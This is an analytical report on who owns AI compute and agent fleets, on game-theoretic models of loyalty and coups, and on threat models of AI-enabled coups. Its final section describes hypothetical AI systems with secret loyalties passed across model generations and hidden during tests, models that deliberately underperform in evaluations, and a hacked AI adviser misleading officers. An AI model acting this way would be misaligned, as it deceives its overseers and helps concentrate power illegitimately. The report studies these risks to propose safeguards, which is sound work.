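# Central control over AI computing power and agent fleets owned by several companies

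## Who holds AI compute and agents, and what it means to control them

A small number of private companies own most of the specialised hardware that runs advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those companies, and the AI developers who rent from them, also run AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous model would have to act through machines that somebody else owns, and so would a political leader who wanted to use thousands of agents against opponents. Whether either could succeed depends partly on law and partly on engineering.

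### Chips, models and agents

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI needs, chiefly very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but Google and Amazon also have their own, called TPUs and Trainium. "Compute" means these chips together with the data centres that house them. Since one chip may be several times as fast as another, analysts count in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is approximate because it is based on specification sheets, and memory and software can make a chip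 more or less useful than its rating suggests.

A data centre is a building or campus that supplies chips with power, cooling and network connections. Analysts usually give its size in megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling.

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of data through accelerators and adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and they are saved as a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough compute can run the model. Controlling weights is very different from controlling chips because weights can be copied. If a government seizes a chip, the owner no longer has it, but if someone copies the weights, the owner still has the original and may never learn that a second copy exists.

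An agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary software. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, such as running a program or searching a database, and returns the result so the model can propose the next action. This repeats until the task ends. One copy of the model's weights, loaded onto a group of accelerators, can serve many agents at once, so an operator who wants more agents mainly needs more compute. An agent fleet is a large number of agents that one operator runs at the same time.

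In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. This is the company's own figure for August, and it covers only that platform, so it excludes the agents that customers run on Claude.

### The parties behind one running agent

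Suppose an insurer uses an agent to sort claims. The insurer, as the customer, sets the task and gives the agent access to its files. A model developer trained the model. A cloud operator runs the servers and rents them to the developer or directly to the insurer. Another company may own the building, and often the chips in it, which it bought from the chipmaker.

Far fewer companies operate upstream of the chip maker. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, lists the choke points. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. An authority with control over one of these firms could cut off the supply of new accelerators, but this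 would not affect the millions already installed.

Actual chains are more complicated than the insurer's. The Texas site known as OpenAI Stargate Abilene belongs to Oracle. Colossus 1, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired). Its competitor Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Microsoft rents some accelerators from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. Ownership of the hardware can also be unclear, because outside investors hold a share of some sites through joint ventures, and some companies have pledged their data centres as collateral for debt.

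Developers do not always operate their own models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but, as Epoch AI notes, has no operational control over the computers that run them. The computing power Microsoft uses to serve these models may be roughly a quarter of what OpenAI uses. An order addressed only to OpenAI would leave Microsoft in control of those computers.

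### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s, most of it in its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may run to many tens of thousands of chips a year, which is very little compared with a gap of millions, though it would be a lot of hardware for a single secret project.

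These estimates also don't trace every chip to a named company. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips as traced. Another 1.12 million are in the Chinese total, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unidentified owners. Some of those 3.36 million chips could be hidden capacity, meaning compute that an authority does not know exists or cannot locate.

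The largest sites are easier to see, because satellites can photograph them and builders need permits. In late November 2026 the five with the most IT power were these, in Epoch AI's data:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
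| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking is not firm. Earlier in the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. It states that four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the gap between the top two sites is smaller than that. The error margin does not change the general picture of a few very large, mostly American sites. The database covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Texas has more than any other state. In September, when the database held 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest was at sites the researchers had not yet mapped, many of them smaller.

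Ownership says little about who decides what the chips compute. For that one needs figures on use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supplies for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
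| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, and because the researchers had to guess how Google and Meta divide their hardware between their AI laboratories and their other work. SpaceXAI's place in the table also dates from before it began renting out capacity to companies including Google and Anthropic.

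The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Other uses included recommendation systems for advertising and social media, the work of smaller developers, and models for images, biology or robotics. An authority that gave orders only to the leading developers would therefore miss most accelerators, any of which could in principle run a copied model. Orders to the five big owners would cover about 70%, along with much computing unrelated to advanced models. The leading developers' share may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI that assumes 2025 growth rates continue, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that these rates can last, since by then the two firms would be nearing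 the limits of the chip industry's total output.

### What effective control consists of

In this report, *the centre* is the authority that seeks to direct other people's compute and agents, and a *holder* is a company that owns or operates them. The centre has effective control over a holder's compute and agents when it can see what they do, direct them, stop them, and prevent others from directing them. Each ability comes in degrees, and the centre may have one without the rest.

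Even the holder of an agent fleet observes it largely through other software. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action of the company's internal agents before it takes effect. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. Outsiders see only what the company lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of work inside Anthropic in 2026 at the company's invitation, and Anthropic removed parts of the published findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement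 in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and cited commercial secrecy and the risk of helping others to go faster. A centre that relies on the holder's consent for its information can lose access whenever the holder withdraws that consent, which is likely to happen when the information matters most.

A controller can stop AI systems by crude means. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all of a facility's chips are in one building, its operator can cut power to them all from a single point, and they treat complete shutdown as the measure that still works when finer monitoring leaves doubt. Directing a fleet to do new work is much harder, because it requires the passwords, the software that assigns tasks and, in practice, people who know how the system fits together. Police who occupy a data centre can shut it down the same evening but may be unable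 to make it do anything else for weeks. A central controller has not excluded others from a fleet if anyone else still has a working password, or from a model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere.

Effective control depends more on *reach* than on ownership or legal authority. Reach is the centre's ability to make a command take effect inside machines it does not own. Ownership is title to the machines, and legal authority is the right to give an order that the holder has a duty to obey. A government can have full legal authority over a company but no technical means of accessing its servers, so its order takes effect only if the company's employees carry it out. An intruder with stolen passwords has reach but no legal authority. A company such as Oracle owns chips that it rents to a customer, who chooses what they run each day.

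Suppose a government orders a firm to halt a model it trained, but a second firm hosts the model and sells access to its own customers, and a third has copied the weights to its own servers. The developer complies at once and shuts down every copy it runs. The second firm's copies keep running, because the developer cannot switch them off and can only ask the host to do so or appeal to a contract. A second order, to the host, may work, but it may have no legal force if the servers are in another country. Cutting power to the building would also halt the work of every other tenant. Neither the developer nor the host can stop the third firm's copy. The government has to learn that the copy exists, find the servers, and reach them before someone makes another. A government order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 made such questions practical.

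The government needs control over all three firms to halt the model everywhere, but to use it, the government needs only one cooperative firm with a copy and enough compute. The other two firms' refusal matters only if they can interfere or if the government wants exclusive use of the model.

### Who the centre might be

A national government is the obvious candidate for the centre. It starts with legal authority but usually has little reach. A faction or a single leader inside the government might try to act without the rest of it, using the state's authority or merely claiming to have it. A merged national project, in which the state pools the companies' chips, weights and staff, would replace several holders with one, and orders between companies would become orders within an organisation. An international body would depend on its member states to enforce its agreements. A leading company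 could also become a centre if its cloud services, software or agents gave it a hold on its rivals' machines. In principle, an AI system could become one too if it came to direct other systems across several companies, though it would have reach without ownership or any lawful authority.

With any of them, two opposite things can go wrong. The centre may be too weak to stop a holder in time when it builds or runs something dangerous, whether deliberately or because it has lost control of its own agents. Or the centre may be strong enough to seize power through the holders' machines, using their agents for surveillance, sabotage or routine government work that would otherwise need many people's consent. Equipment that helps prevent the first problem can make the second possible. A remote switch that lets a government halt a runaway fleet would also let whoever controls it shut down the computers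 of a rival company, a newspaper or an opposition party.

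## Theory: when holders obey and when they break away

Rulers have usually depended on force that other people commanded, and political scientists have built mathematical models of when those commanders stay loyal. The models cover captains, generals and coups, not AI, so any conclusion about companies that own compute is an extrapolation, and some of the models' assumptions fit those companies poorly.

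### A ruler's promises to his captains

A centre that wants to use holders' machines must offer something in return, such as contracts, protection from competitors or a share in decisions. The holders will ask whether it will keep its promises once it no longer needs them. Myerson (2008) studies this problem on an imaginary island in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*.

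Whoever rules the island collects an income R until a challenger defeats him. Challengers arrive at random, on average λ of them a year. The ruler meets each one with n captains against the challenger's m, and his chance of winning is

p = n^s / (n^s + m^s),

where s measures how much numbers count in battle. Fighting costs each captain c, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. From this Myerson derives the lowest regular pay for which a captain will fight:

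Y = c(δ + λ) / p.

The required pay goes up when the ruler looks likely to lose, because a captain collects it only if his side wins.

After a victory, the ruler can do without his captains until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted to keep their pay for himself. No judge can enforce the bargain. Only the captains can punish him, so his promises are credible only to the extent that they can act together. An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain leaves and the others never hear of it. A ruler with a "weak court" has captains who talk to each other, so cheating one loses him the support of all, but this doesn't hurt him until the next challenger arrives. With a "strong court", the captains' loss of confidence immediately brings on a challenge, and he falls.

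Myerson works through a case with R = 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, s = 1.5 and a challenger every five years on average. If the ruler and his rivals each have 30 captains, he wins half his battles and must pay each captain 2.5, which takes 83% of his income. Keeping the bargain is then worth 100 to him in discounted future income, while cheating all the captains and keeping the whole revenue until the next challenge is worth 360. A weak court can't deter him from cheating, and the captains foresee this, so none join him. A strong court makes the ruler stronger by giving his captains the means to depose him together, which reduces the value of cheating to zero, so he pays them. In the same example, an absolute ruler cannot recruit a single captain once his rivals have more than about 12.

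If the same holds for compute, a centre could more easily recruit holders who were able to jointly withdraw their machines from it. A council where companies could only exchange complaints might not be enough. According to *Accessing the state*, another game-theoretic study of dictatorship, institutions bind a leader only when they shift real power to the elite, for instance by giving its members high posts where they can build their own followings. Shared history can also make promises credible. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, attribute the long life of regimes founded in rebellion to the trust that leaders and commanders built while fighting side by side. A government and five companies that start bargaining in an emergency would have little such trust.

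Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their courtiers and stayed in power, which is an obvious objection to Myerson's argument. He answers that a tyrant can survive by sowing so much suspicion that his captains cannot coordinate, but that such a regime is weak when an outside challenge calls for voluntary effort, and that the tyrant's early supporters must have misjudged him. This answer depends on the ruler needing volunteers, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, doubts that he always will. Davidson argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers who can limit a leader today by refusing to cooperate. If AI workforces were loyal to one leader, the captains would lose their bargaining power, and the argument for a strong court would no longer hold.

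### Strong guards and unknown threats

Myerson's captains keep their ruler honest, but a guard may also want the ruler's place. A force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) disputes the usual inference that rulers in a dangerous world must build large armies and therefore face more coups.

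In their model a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The general decides whether to attempt a coup. After that an outside threat of size T arrives, foreign or domestic, and whoever holds power has to defeat it. Let F be the general's competence multiplied by his resources, on a scale where the ruler's own guard counts as 1. A coup succeeds with probability F/(F + 1), and the general beats the threat with probability F/(F + T). If he stays loyal and survives, he enjoys a benefit b from the existing order. If he usurps and survives, he gets 1. The attempt costs him c either way. He stays loyal when

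T ≥ (F/c) × [F/(F + 1) − (b + c)].

Suppose b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their plots, and a general has F = 4. Against a threat of size 1, he has an 80% chance of surviving. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to him and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat of size 4, his chance of surviving falls to 50%. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. The switch comes at a threat of about 3.3. Above that, he stays loyal because a usurper must face the same enemy, which makes the office worth too little to justify a coup.

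A ruler who knows T can always keep the general loyal by adjusting his resources, although this sometimes leaves the army too weak for its job. Coups occur in the model only when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she thinks the threat is probably small, she arms him lightly, which keeps her safe from him but leaves her exposed to the threat if it is large. If she thinks it is probably large, she arms him heavily, and he turns on her if it is actually small.

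Like the general, AI companies usually know more than a government about what their models can do and how far along their competitors are. Suppose a company persuades a government that a foreign rival is months from a dangerous system, and receives a great deal of compute to meet the danger. If the rival is really years away, the company is likely to find out first. Independent verification would help by narrowing this gap in knowledge. McMahon and Slantchev also find that a ruler does best to appoint the most competent general and limit his resources, rather than appoint a mediocre one. By that reasoning, a government should work with the strongest laboratory and cap its compute.

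McMahon and Slantchev say that they have not built a general model of coups, and they leave out how plotters organise. They also assume that the general's resources are as useful in a coup as against the enemy, which they concede is doubtful for submarines and fighter jets. The assumption fits compute better, because the same accelerators can run defensive and offensive software. Coups are less frequent during wars and crises, which fits the model but also fits simpler explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer opportunities to stage one.

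Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, raises a more damaging objection. An army can also be disloyal by standing aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion brings down the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old one. Paine concludes that only a movement that threatens the entire elite makes a competent army loyal. For companies, standing aside is the easiest kind of disloyalty. A cloud operator that expects to sell to the next government too can carry out an emergency order slowly while it waits to see who wins.

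### Why beliefs about other holders matter

How a holder responds to an order may depend mostly on what it expects the other holders to do. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) centres its theory of coups on this idea, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh assumes that officers belong to the same country, dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he says an officer's main concern when choosing sides is avoiding a civil war.

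Singh models the choice as a coordination game called the battle of the sexes, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. The players prefer different outcomes, but each would rather go along with the other than be left alone. If every officer expects the same side to win, whether the government or the plotters, they all support it and it wins. Plotters therefore try to change expectations by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that the army is already with them. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Journalists can help the plotters without meaning to. Singh points out in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that reports about what "the military" has done usually describe only one faction.

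Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those from the middle or lower ranks, since generals have the authority and connections to control what others hear. Plotters with superior force can still fail, as they did in the Soviet Union in August 1991, when they had far more of it than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account, in which Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament. A minority can also win by influencing what soldiers believe about each other. Davidson describes a plotter with a tenth of the army who occupies the key buildings and silences the main commanders. Most soldiers may oppose him, but they don't know that they are the majority.

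Orbach accepts the theory in outline but doubts how widely it applies. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data leave out everything before 1950. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Officers regarded his word as sacred, so nobody of importance could take the rebels' side after that. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, adds a Ghanaian case from 1967, in which plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

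Those cases suggest that people's expectations about what others will do matter a great deal, but a recognised authority can settle them. For companies, a court ruling could do what the emperor's order did in Tokyo. Executives who would ignore a doubtful decree might all comply once a court upheld it, partly because each would expect the others to.

### Five holders and one centre

An invented example shows how the distribution of compute affects such expectations. Five holders have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the compute. The centre can punish holders who defy an order only if those who obey have at least 60% between them, because it needs their machines to replace the services it cuts off, trace copied models and defend its own networks. Obeying costs a holder 1 unit in lost business, being punished costs 5, and defying without being punished costs nothing.

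If all five holders obey, none has a reason to defy alone. If the largest did, the other four would still have 70%, enough for the centre to punish it, and it would lose 5 instead of 1. A smaller holder that defied would leave the centre with even more. If all five defy, a holder that returns to obedience alone brings the centre at most 30%, which is too little to punish anyone, so it loses 1 and gains nothing. Both situations are stable, so the same centre with the same legal powers could face either. With these payoffs, no mixture of obedience and defiance is stable.

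Then the two largest holders merge into a firm with 55%. Myerson, citing earlier work on weak rulers, warns of a captain whose trusted following is too large compared with the ruler's, and the merged firm is such a captain. If it defies, the remaining 45% isn't enough for the centre to punish it. The other three then gain nothing by obeying, so they defy too, and "all obey" is no longer stable.

Finally, the centre gains a way to shut down accelerators directly, perhaps through functions built into the chips. It now needs less help from obedient holders, so the threshold drops to 40%. The remaining 45% is enough, and the centre can once again punish the merged firm.

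| Situation | Obedient share the centre needs | Share left if the largest holder defies alone | Can the centre punish it? | Is "all obey" stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate holders | 60% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Two largest merged | 60% | 45% | No | No |
| Merged, with direct shutdown | 40% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

"All defy" remains stable in every row, even with the shutdown in place. But the merged firm could end it alone by obeying, since its 55% would give the centre more than it needs. If the centre paid the firm slightly more than it would lose by obeying, the firm would obey and the other three would have to follow. The shutdown also deters the merged firm only if it defies alone. If the smallest holder joined it, the other holders would have only 35%, and the two would be safe from the shutdown.

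The lower threshold makes the opposite danger worse. With five separate holders and a 40% threshold, the centre could use the 30% and 10% holders to coerce the other three, which own most of the compute, into obeying an unlawful order as easily as a lawful one. Any threshold below 50% also allows two centres to exist at once. If the government split into two factions, one backed by the merged firm's 55% and the other by the remaining 45%, each could punish the other's supporters under a 40% threshold. A 60% threshold would prevent this because neither faction could reach it.

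The order of decisions also matters. If the holders announce theirs one after another, starting with the largest, the 25% holder will know when the 30% holder has refused, and that both will be safe if it refuses too. The largest holder can foresee this, so it refuses. A centre would therefore want to punish the first refusal before the second holder decides, or get everyone to agree at the same time. All of this assumes that the holders would rather defy the centre if they could get away with it. Companies that agree with an order, because they too want a dangerous model stopped, will obey without a threat.

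### Forms of defiance

A company that openly refuses an order, and usually goes to court over it, gives the centre a clear opponent. By Singh's reasoning, a public refusal that goes unpunished for a few days harms the centre more than losing one company's machines, because every other holder now thinks the centre is less likely to enforce its orders.

Slow or false compliance is harder to deal with than open refusal. A company may accept the order and then find technical reasons for delay, or report a shutdown while some copies keep running. In the five-holder example, suppose the 30% holder refuses openly and the 20% holder only pretends to obey. The centre thinks it has 70% on its side and begins to punish the refuser, but it has only 50%, so the punishment fails in public.

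A company may also relocate by moving its work, model weights and key staff to a country that will protect it. Much of this is routine for a cloud operator with sites on several continents, and may draw little attention at first. The accelerators in the home country stay behind, so relocation works only to the extent that the new host has spare compute and is willing to quarrel with the home country.

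Holders can also refuse as an alliance. Four of the ten possible pairs in the example have more than 40% together and could defy the centre safely. The 30% and 10% holders could not, because they would leave the centre exactly the 60% it needs. Such alliances are fragile because the centre can offer any member a reward for returning. They may also stay small, because every new partner must receive a full share when members divide the proceeds equally. In Myerson's numerical example, captains who share equally prefer a group of 22 against rivals with 30, while a single leader would choose 30.

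Sometimes a company splits internally. The chief executive may obey while the engineers refuse, or a foreign subsidiary may follow local law against its parent's wishes. Singh divides coups into those from the top, middle and bottom of an army, which suggests looking at each level of a company separately, down to the administrators who have access to the machines. A split can also help the centre. If the merged firm in the example broke up into the two firms that formed it and the smaller one obeyed, the centre would have 70% again.

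A company's agents may keep following their owner after the company's employees have decided to obey the centre. The centre can bypass the chief executive and appeal directly to employees, some of whom may listen. If the agents accept instructions only from the owner, the centre has to use cruder measures, such as revoking their passwords or cutting the power. A fleet need not be large to threaten the centre. Davidson suggests, of AI systems in government and the military, that a coup could succeed with only a tenth of them loyal to its leaders if the rest respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing.

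### What a breakaway holder can take

Model weights are the easiest thing to take, since a large model's file fits on storage equipment that one person can carry. The company's software and its employees' knowledge can move too, if the employees are willing. Accelerators are much harder to move, and the power supply can't be moved at all. A large site holds hundreds of thousands of accelerators in racks with their own cooling and networks, and a convoy of trucks carrying them would be easy to notice.

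If they broke away, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their computing power, could be left with excellent models and almost nothing to run them on. Oracle, which rents computing power out, would keep its buildings and chips but has no comparable models. Google and Meta have both, so a complete split is more feasible for them than for a developer that rents.

How long a breakaway holder could last depends first on electricity. A government that controls the grid around a site can shut it down in about a day, or later if the site has backup generators, which operators install to cover outages of hours or days. A site with its own gas turbines still depends on a pipeline. If a foreign government supplies the power and guards the site, the holder can last as long as its hardware, and accelerators keep working for years. If a tenth of those still running failed every year (an assumed rate) and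 the holder could not replace any, 59% would remain after five years. That would be plenty to run existing models and a sizeable agent fleet.

A holder that broke away would fall behind long before its machines wore out, because it would get no new accelerators unless the few chip and memory makers agreed to supply it. If the world's compute tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, a holder that started with 30% and received nothing new would have 10% after one year and just over 3% after two. Slower growth would slow the decline. A breakaway holder has the most power in its first months, when its models are still current and its share is still large, so a centre that expects to win by waiting has to get through those months first.

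### How far companies resemble captains

Captains in Myerson's model live on what the ruler pays them. AI companies live mostly on customers and investors, so a government contract attracts them less and losing a market threatens them more. The model in *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson, 2008) fits them better. In it, the ruler is tempted to seize private investments. Myerson argues that where citizens are free to speak and organise, a seizure can cause a scandal that drives the ruler from office. In a tightly controlled state the ruler risks little, and investors who know this stay away. Data centres are an extreme case of such an investment because they are expensive and cannot be withdrawn once built. Their owners can refuse to build more, but this takes years to hurt a government, whereas a captain can desert before the next battle.

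Myerson assumes that no outsider can enforce the bargain between ruler and captains, but working courts can enforce one between a government and a company. The company can sue over an unlawful order, the government can sue over a refusal, and both usually accept the result. Directors also answer to shareholders, who rarely want to risk the whole business in a fight with the state. The theory therefore applies less to ordinary disputes between a government and a company than to situations where courts are absent or ignored, such as when a faction claims to be the government or an international body has no court that can compel its members.

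Companies also have no weapons of their own. They can't march on the capital as the Wagner mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, and the coup in McMahon and Slantchev's model has no direct equivalent for them. They can withhold services that the state needs or, in the worst case, turn agents against its networks. Paine's objection is therefore more relevant to them than the original dilemma. This would change if armed forces came to run on the companies' models. Davidson observes that a company planning a coup through military AI would face a serious obstacle if a rival's systems controlled half of the forces, which is a reason for a government to buy from more than one supplier.

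Another difference is that Singh's officers are unsure of one another's intentions, because they are numerous, scattered and afraid to reveal their opinions. The heads of five companies can telephone one another, though competition law may limit what they can agree on. Bluffing them about what the others have decided would therefore be harder than bluffing an army, at least for more than a few hours.

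The most important difference from an army at present may be that engineers can resign and find another job within weeks, while soldiers who walk away during a mutiny risk execution. A chief executive who wants to defy a lawful order needs willing engineers, and so does a government that wants to misuse a company's machines. As agents take over more of the staff's tasks, fewer people can stop either of them by refusing to help.

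## Threat analyses and scenarios

Myerson's captains and Singh's officers could refuse to act, and so can an engineer. Several researchers have asked what would happen to a state once AI systems did the work of the people who can now refuse. Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, so they rely on arguments and fictional scenarios. Researchers can use these to identify the steps a takeover would need and where someone could interrupt it, but not to estimate how likely a takeover is, because there are no attempts to count.

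### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that controls robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They estimated that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, if AI had by then become as efficient as the human brain.

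Forethought thinks institutions might well install AI workforces loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a request that military robots follow his orders sounds reasonable. It is also hard to write a rule for what a robot should do when two authorities disagree about the law, and during a war nobody may take the time to try. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if he gives an illegal order.

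Loyalty can also be secret. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while it furthers someone else's aims. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person best placed to plant one, in roughly these steps:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow instructions.
2. He tells those systems to build the next generation so that it secretly answers to him.
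3. That generation passes the same loyalty to its successors and conceals it during tests.
4. The army buys the successors, or uses them to design its weapons.
5. The chief executive gives the order.

The army's inspectors become involved only at the fourth step, when the loyalty may be several generations old. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the training data, the training code and its history as well as the finished model. It also proposes a digital fingerprint, a short code that a developer computes from the model weights right after training and stores in several safe places. Any later change to the weights would change the code, which would expose somebody who tampered with a finished model. The fingerprint would not expose a chief executive who planted the loyalty during training, because it would be computed from a model that was already compromised.

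Experimental support for secret loyalties is limited. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought concedes that the deception seen by 2025 was basic and easy to discover. Planting a loyalty in a major model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The experiments show that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that the goal could survive a thorough audit or pass from one model generation to the next.

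Exclusive access to the best AI could be enough for a coup even if the army and the ministries used no AI. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the army's weapons, and one with far better engineering could build its own in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. The group might also get better political advice than its opponents. In another of Forethought's hypothetical cases, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the military supports the coup. Singh's plotters needed a broadcasting station to create that belief, whereas here each officer would hear it privately from a source he trusted. A few telephone calls between loyal commanders might still expose the lie.

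All three dangers grow when fewer organisations develop advanced AI and when fewer people inside them can use it. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, since the largest training runs were on course to cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. A company whose AI sped up its research might also get far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge the companies. Inside a company, security rules could bar ordinary employees from the strongest models while exempting executives and senior officials, and AI could replace the researchers who need access today.

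| Danger | Effect of having fewer developers | Effect of having fewer people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | The state cannot turn to another supplier if the only one accepts bad rules | Fewer employees can object to the rules |
| Secret loyalties | No outside auditor has AI of similar ability | Executives can have a loyalty planted without telling staff |
| Exclusive access | No competitor pushes the leader to release its best models | A few people can use unreleased models and hide how good they are |

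The dangers also reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce inside a company could build secret loyalties into the products the company sells. A secretly loyal system could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate the capabilities its master controls.

An obvious objection to any safeguard is that a leader trying to seize power would remove it. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need more than one party's agreement to change, and that people have less excuse to drop a measure that barely slows the work. It also suspects that many potential plotters would take an opportunity to seize power but would not spend years creating one. That last claim is a guess about character, and the point about contracts is weakest in an emergency, when a government may have powers to override them.

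Timing is a better reason to doubt the argument, which is strongest if AI becomes superhuman at hacking, strategy and weapons design at about the same time, before governments have adapted. Forethought thinks this could happen once AI automates AI research. If the abilities arrived years apart, governments could use strong hacking tools to find and fix flaws in their networks before anyone had capable robot soldiers that could be hacked.

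### What changes when several firms hold the systems

If a military bought AI from several independent developers, the rival systems would be an obstacle to anyone plotting to seize power. Forethought adds that one developer's systems could monitor another's. A plotter would then seem to need the support of several companies. Suppose that four companies each supply a quarter of an army's autonomous vehicles, and a president wants to use them against the legislature. How many companies he must win over depends on what the other companies' vehicles do when he acts.

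| Behaviour of the vehicles he does not control | Companies he must win over |
|---|---|
| They stand still when orders conflict | One |
| They resist, and the larger force wins | Three |
| All four companies used one developer's AI to design them, and it planted a secret loyalty | None, if he has that developer |

In this example, programming AI weapons to stand down during a constitutional dispute cuts the number of companies the president needs from three to one. A plotter who controls only a tenth of an army benefits in the same way if the rest stays passive. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever held the switches could use them to stop a coup or to disable the vehicles that would have resisted one.

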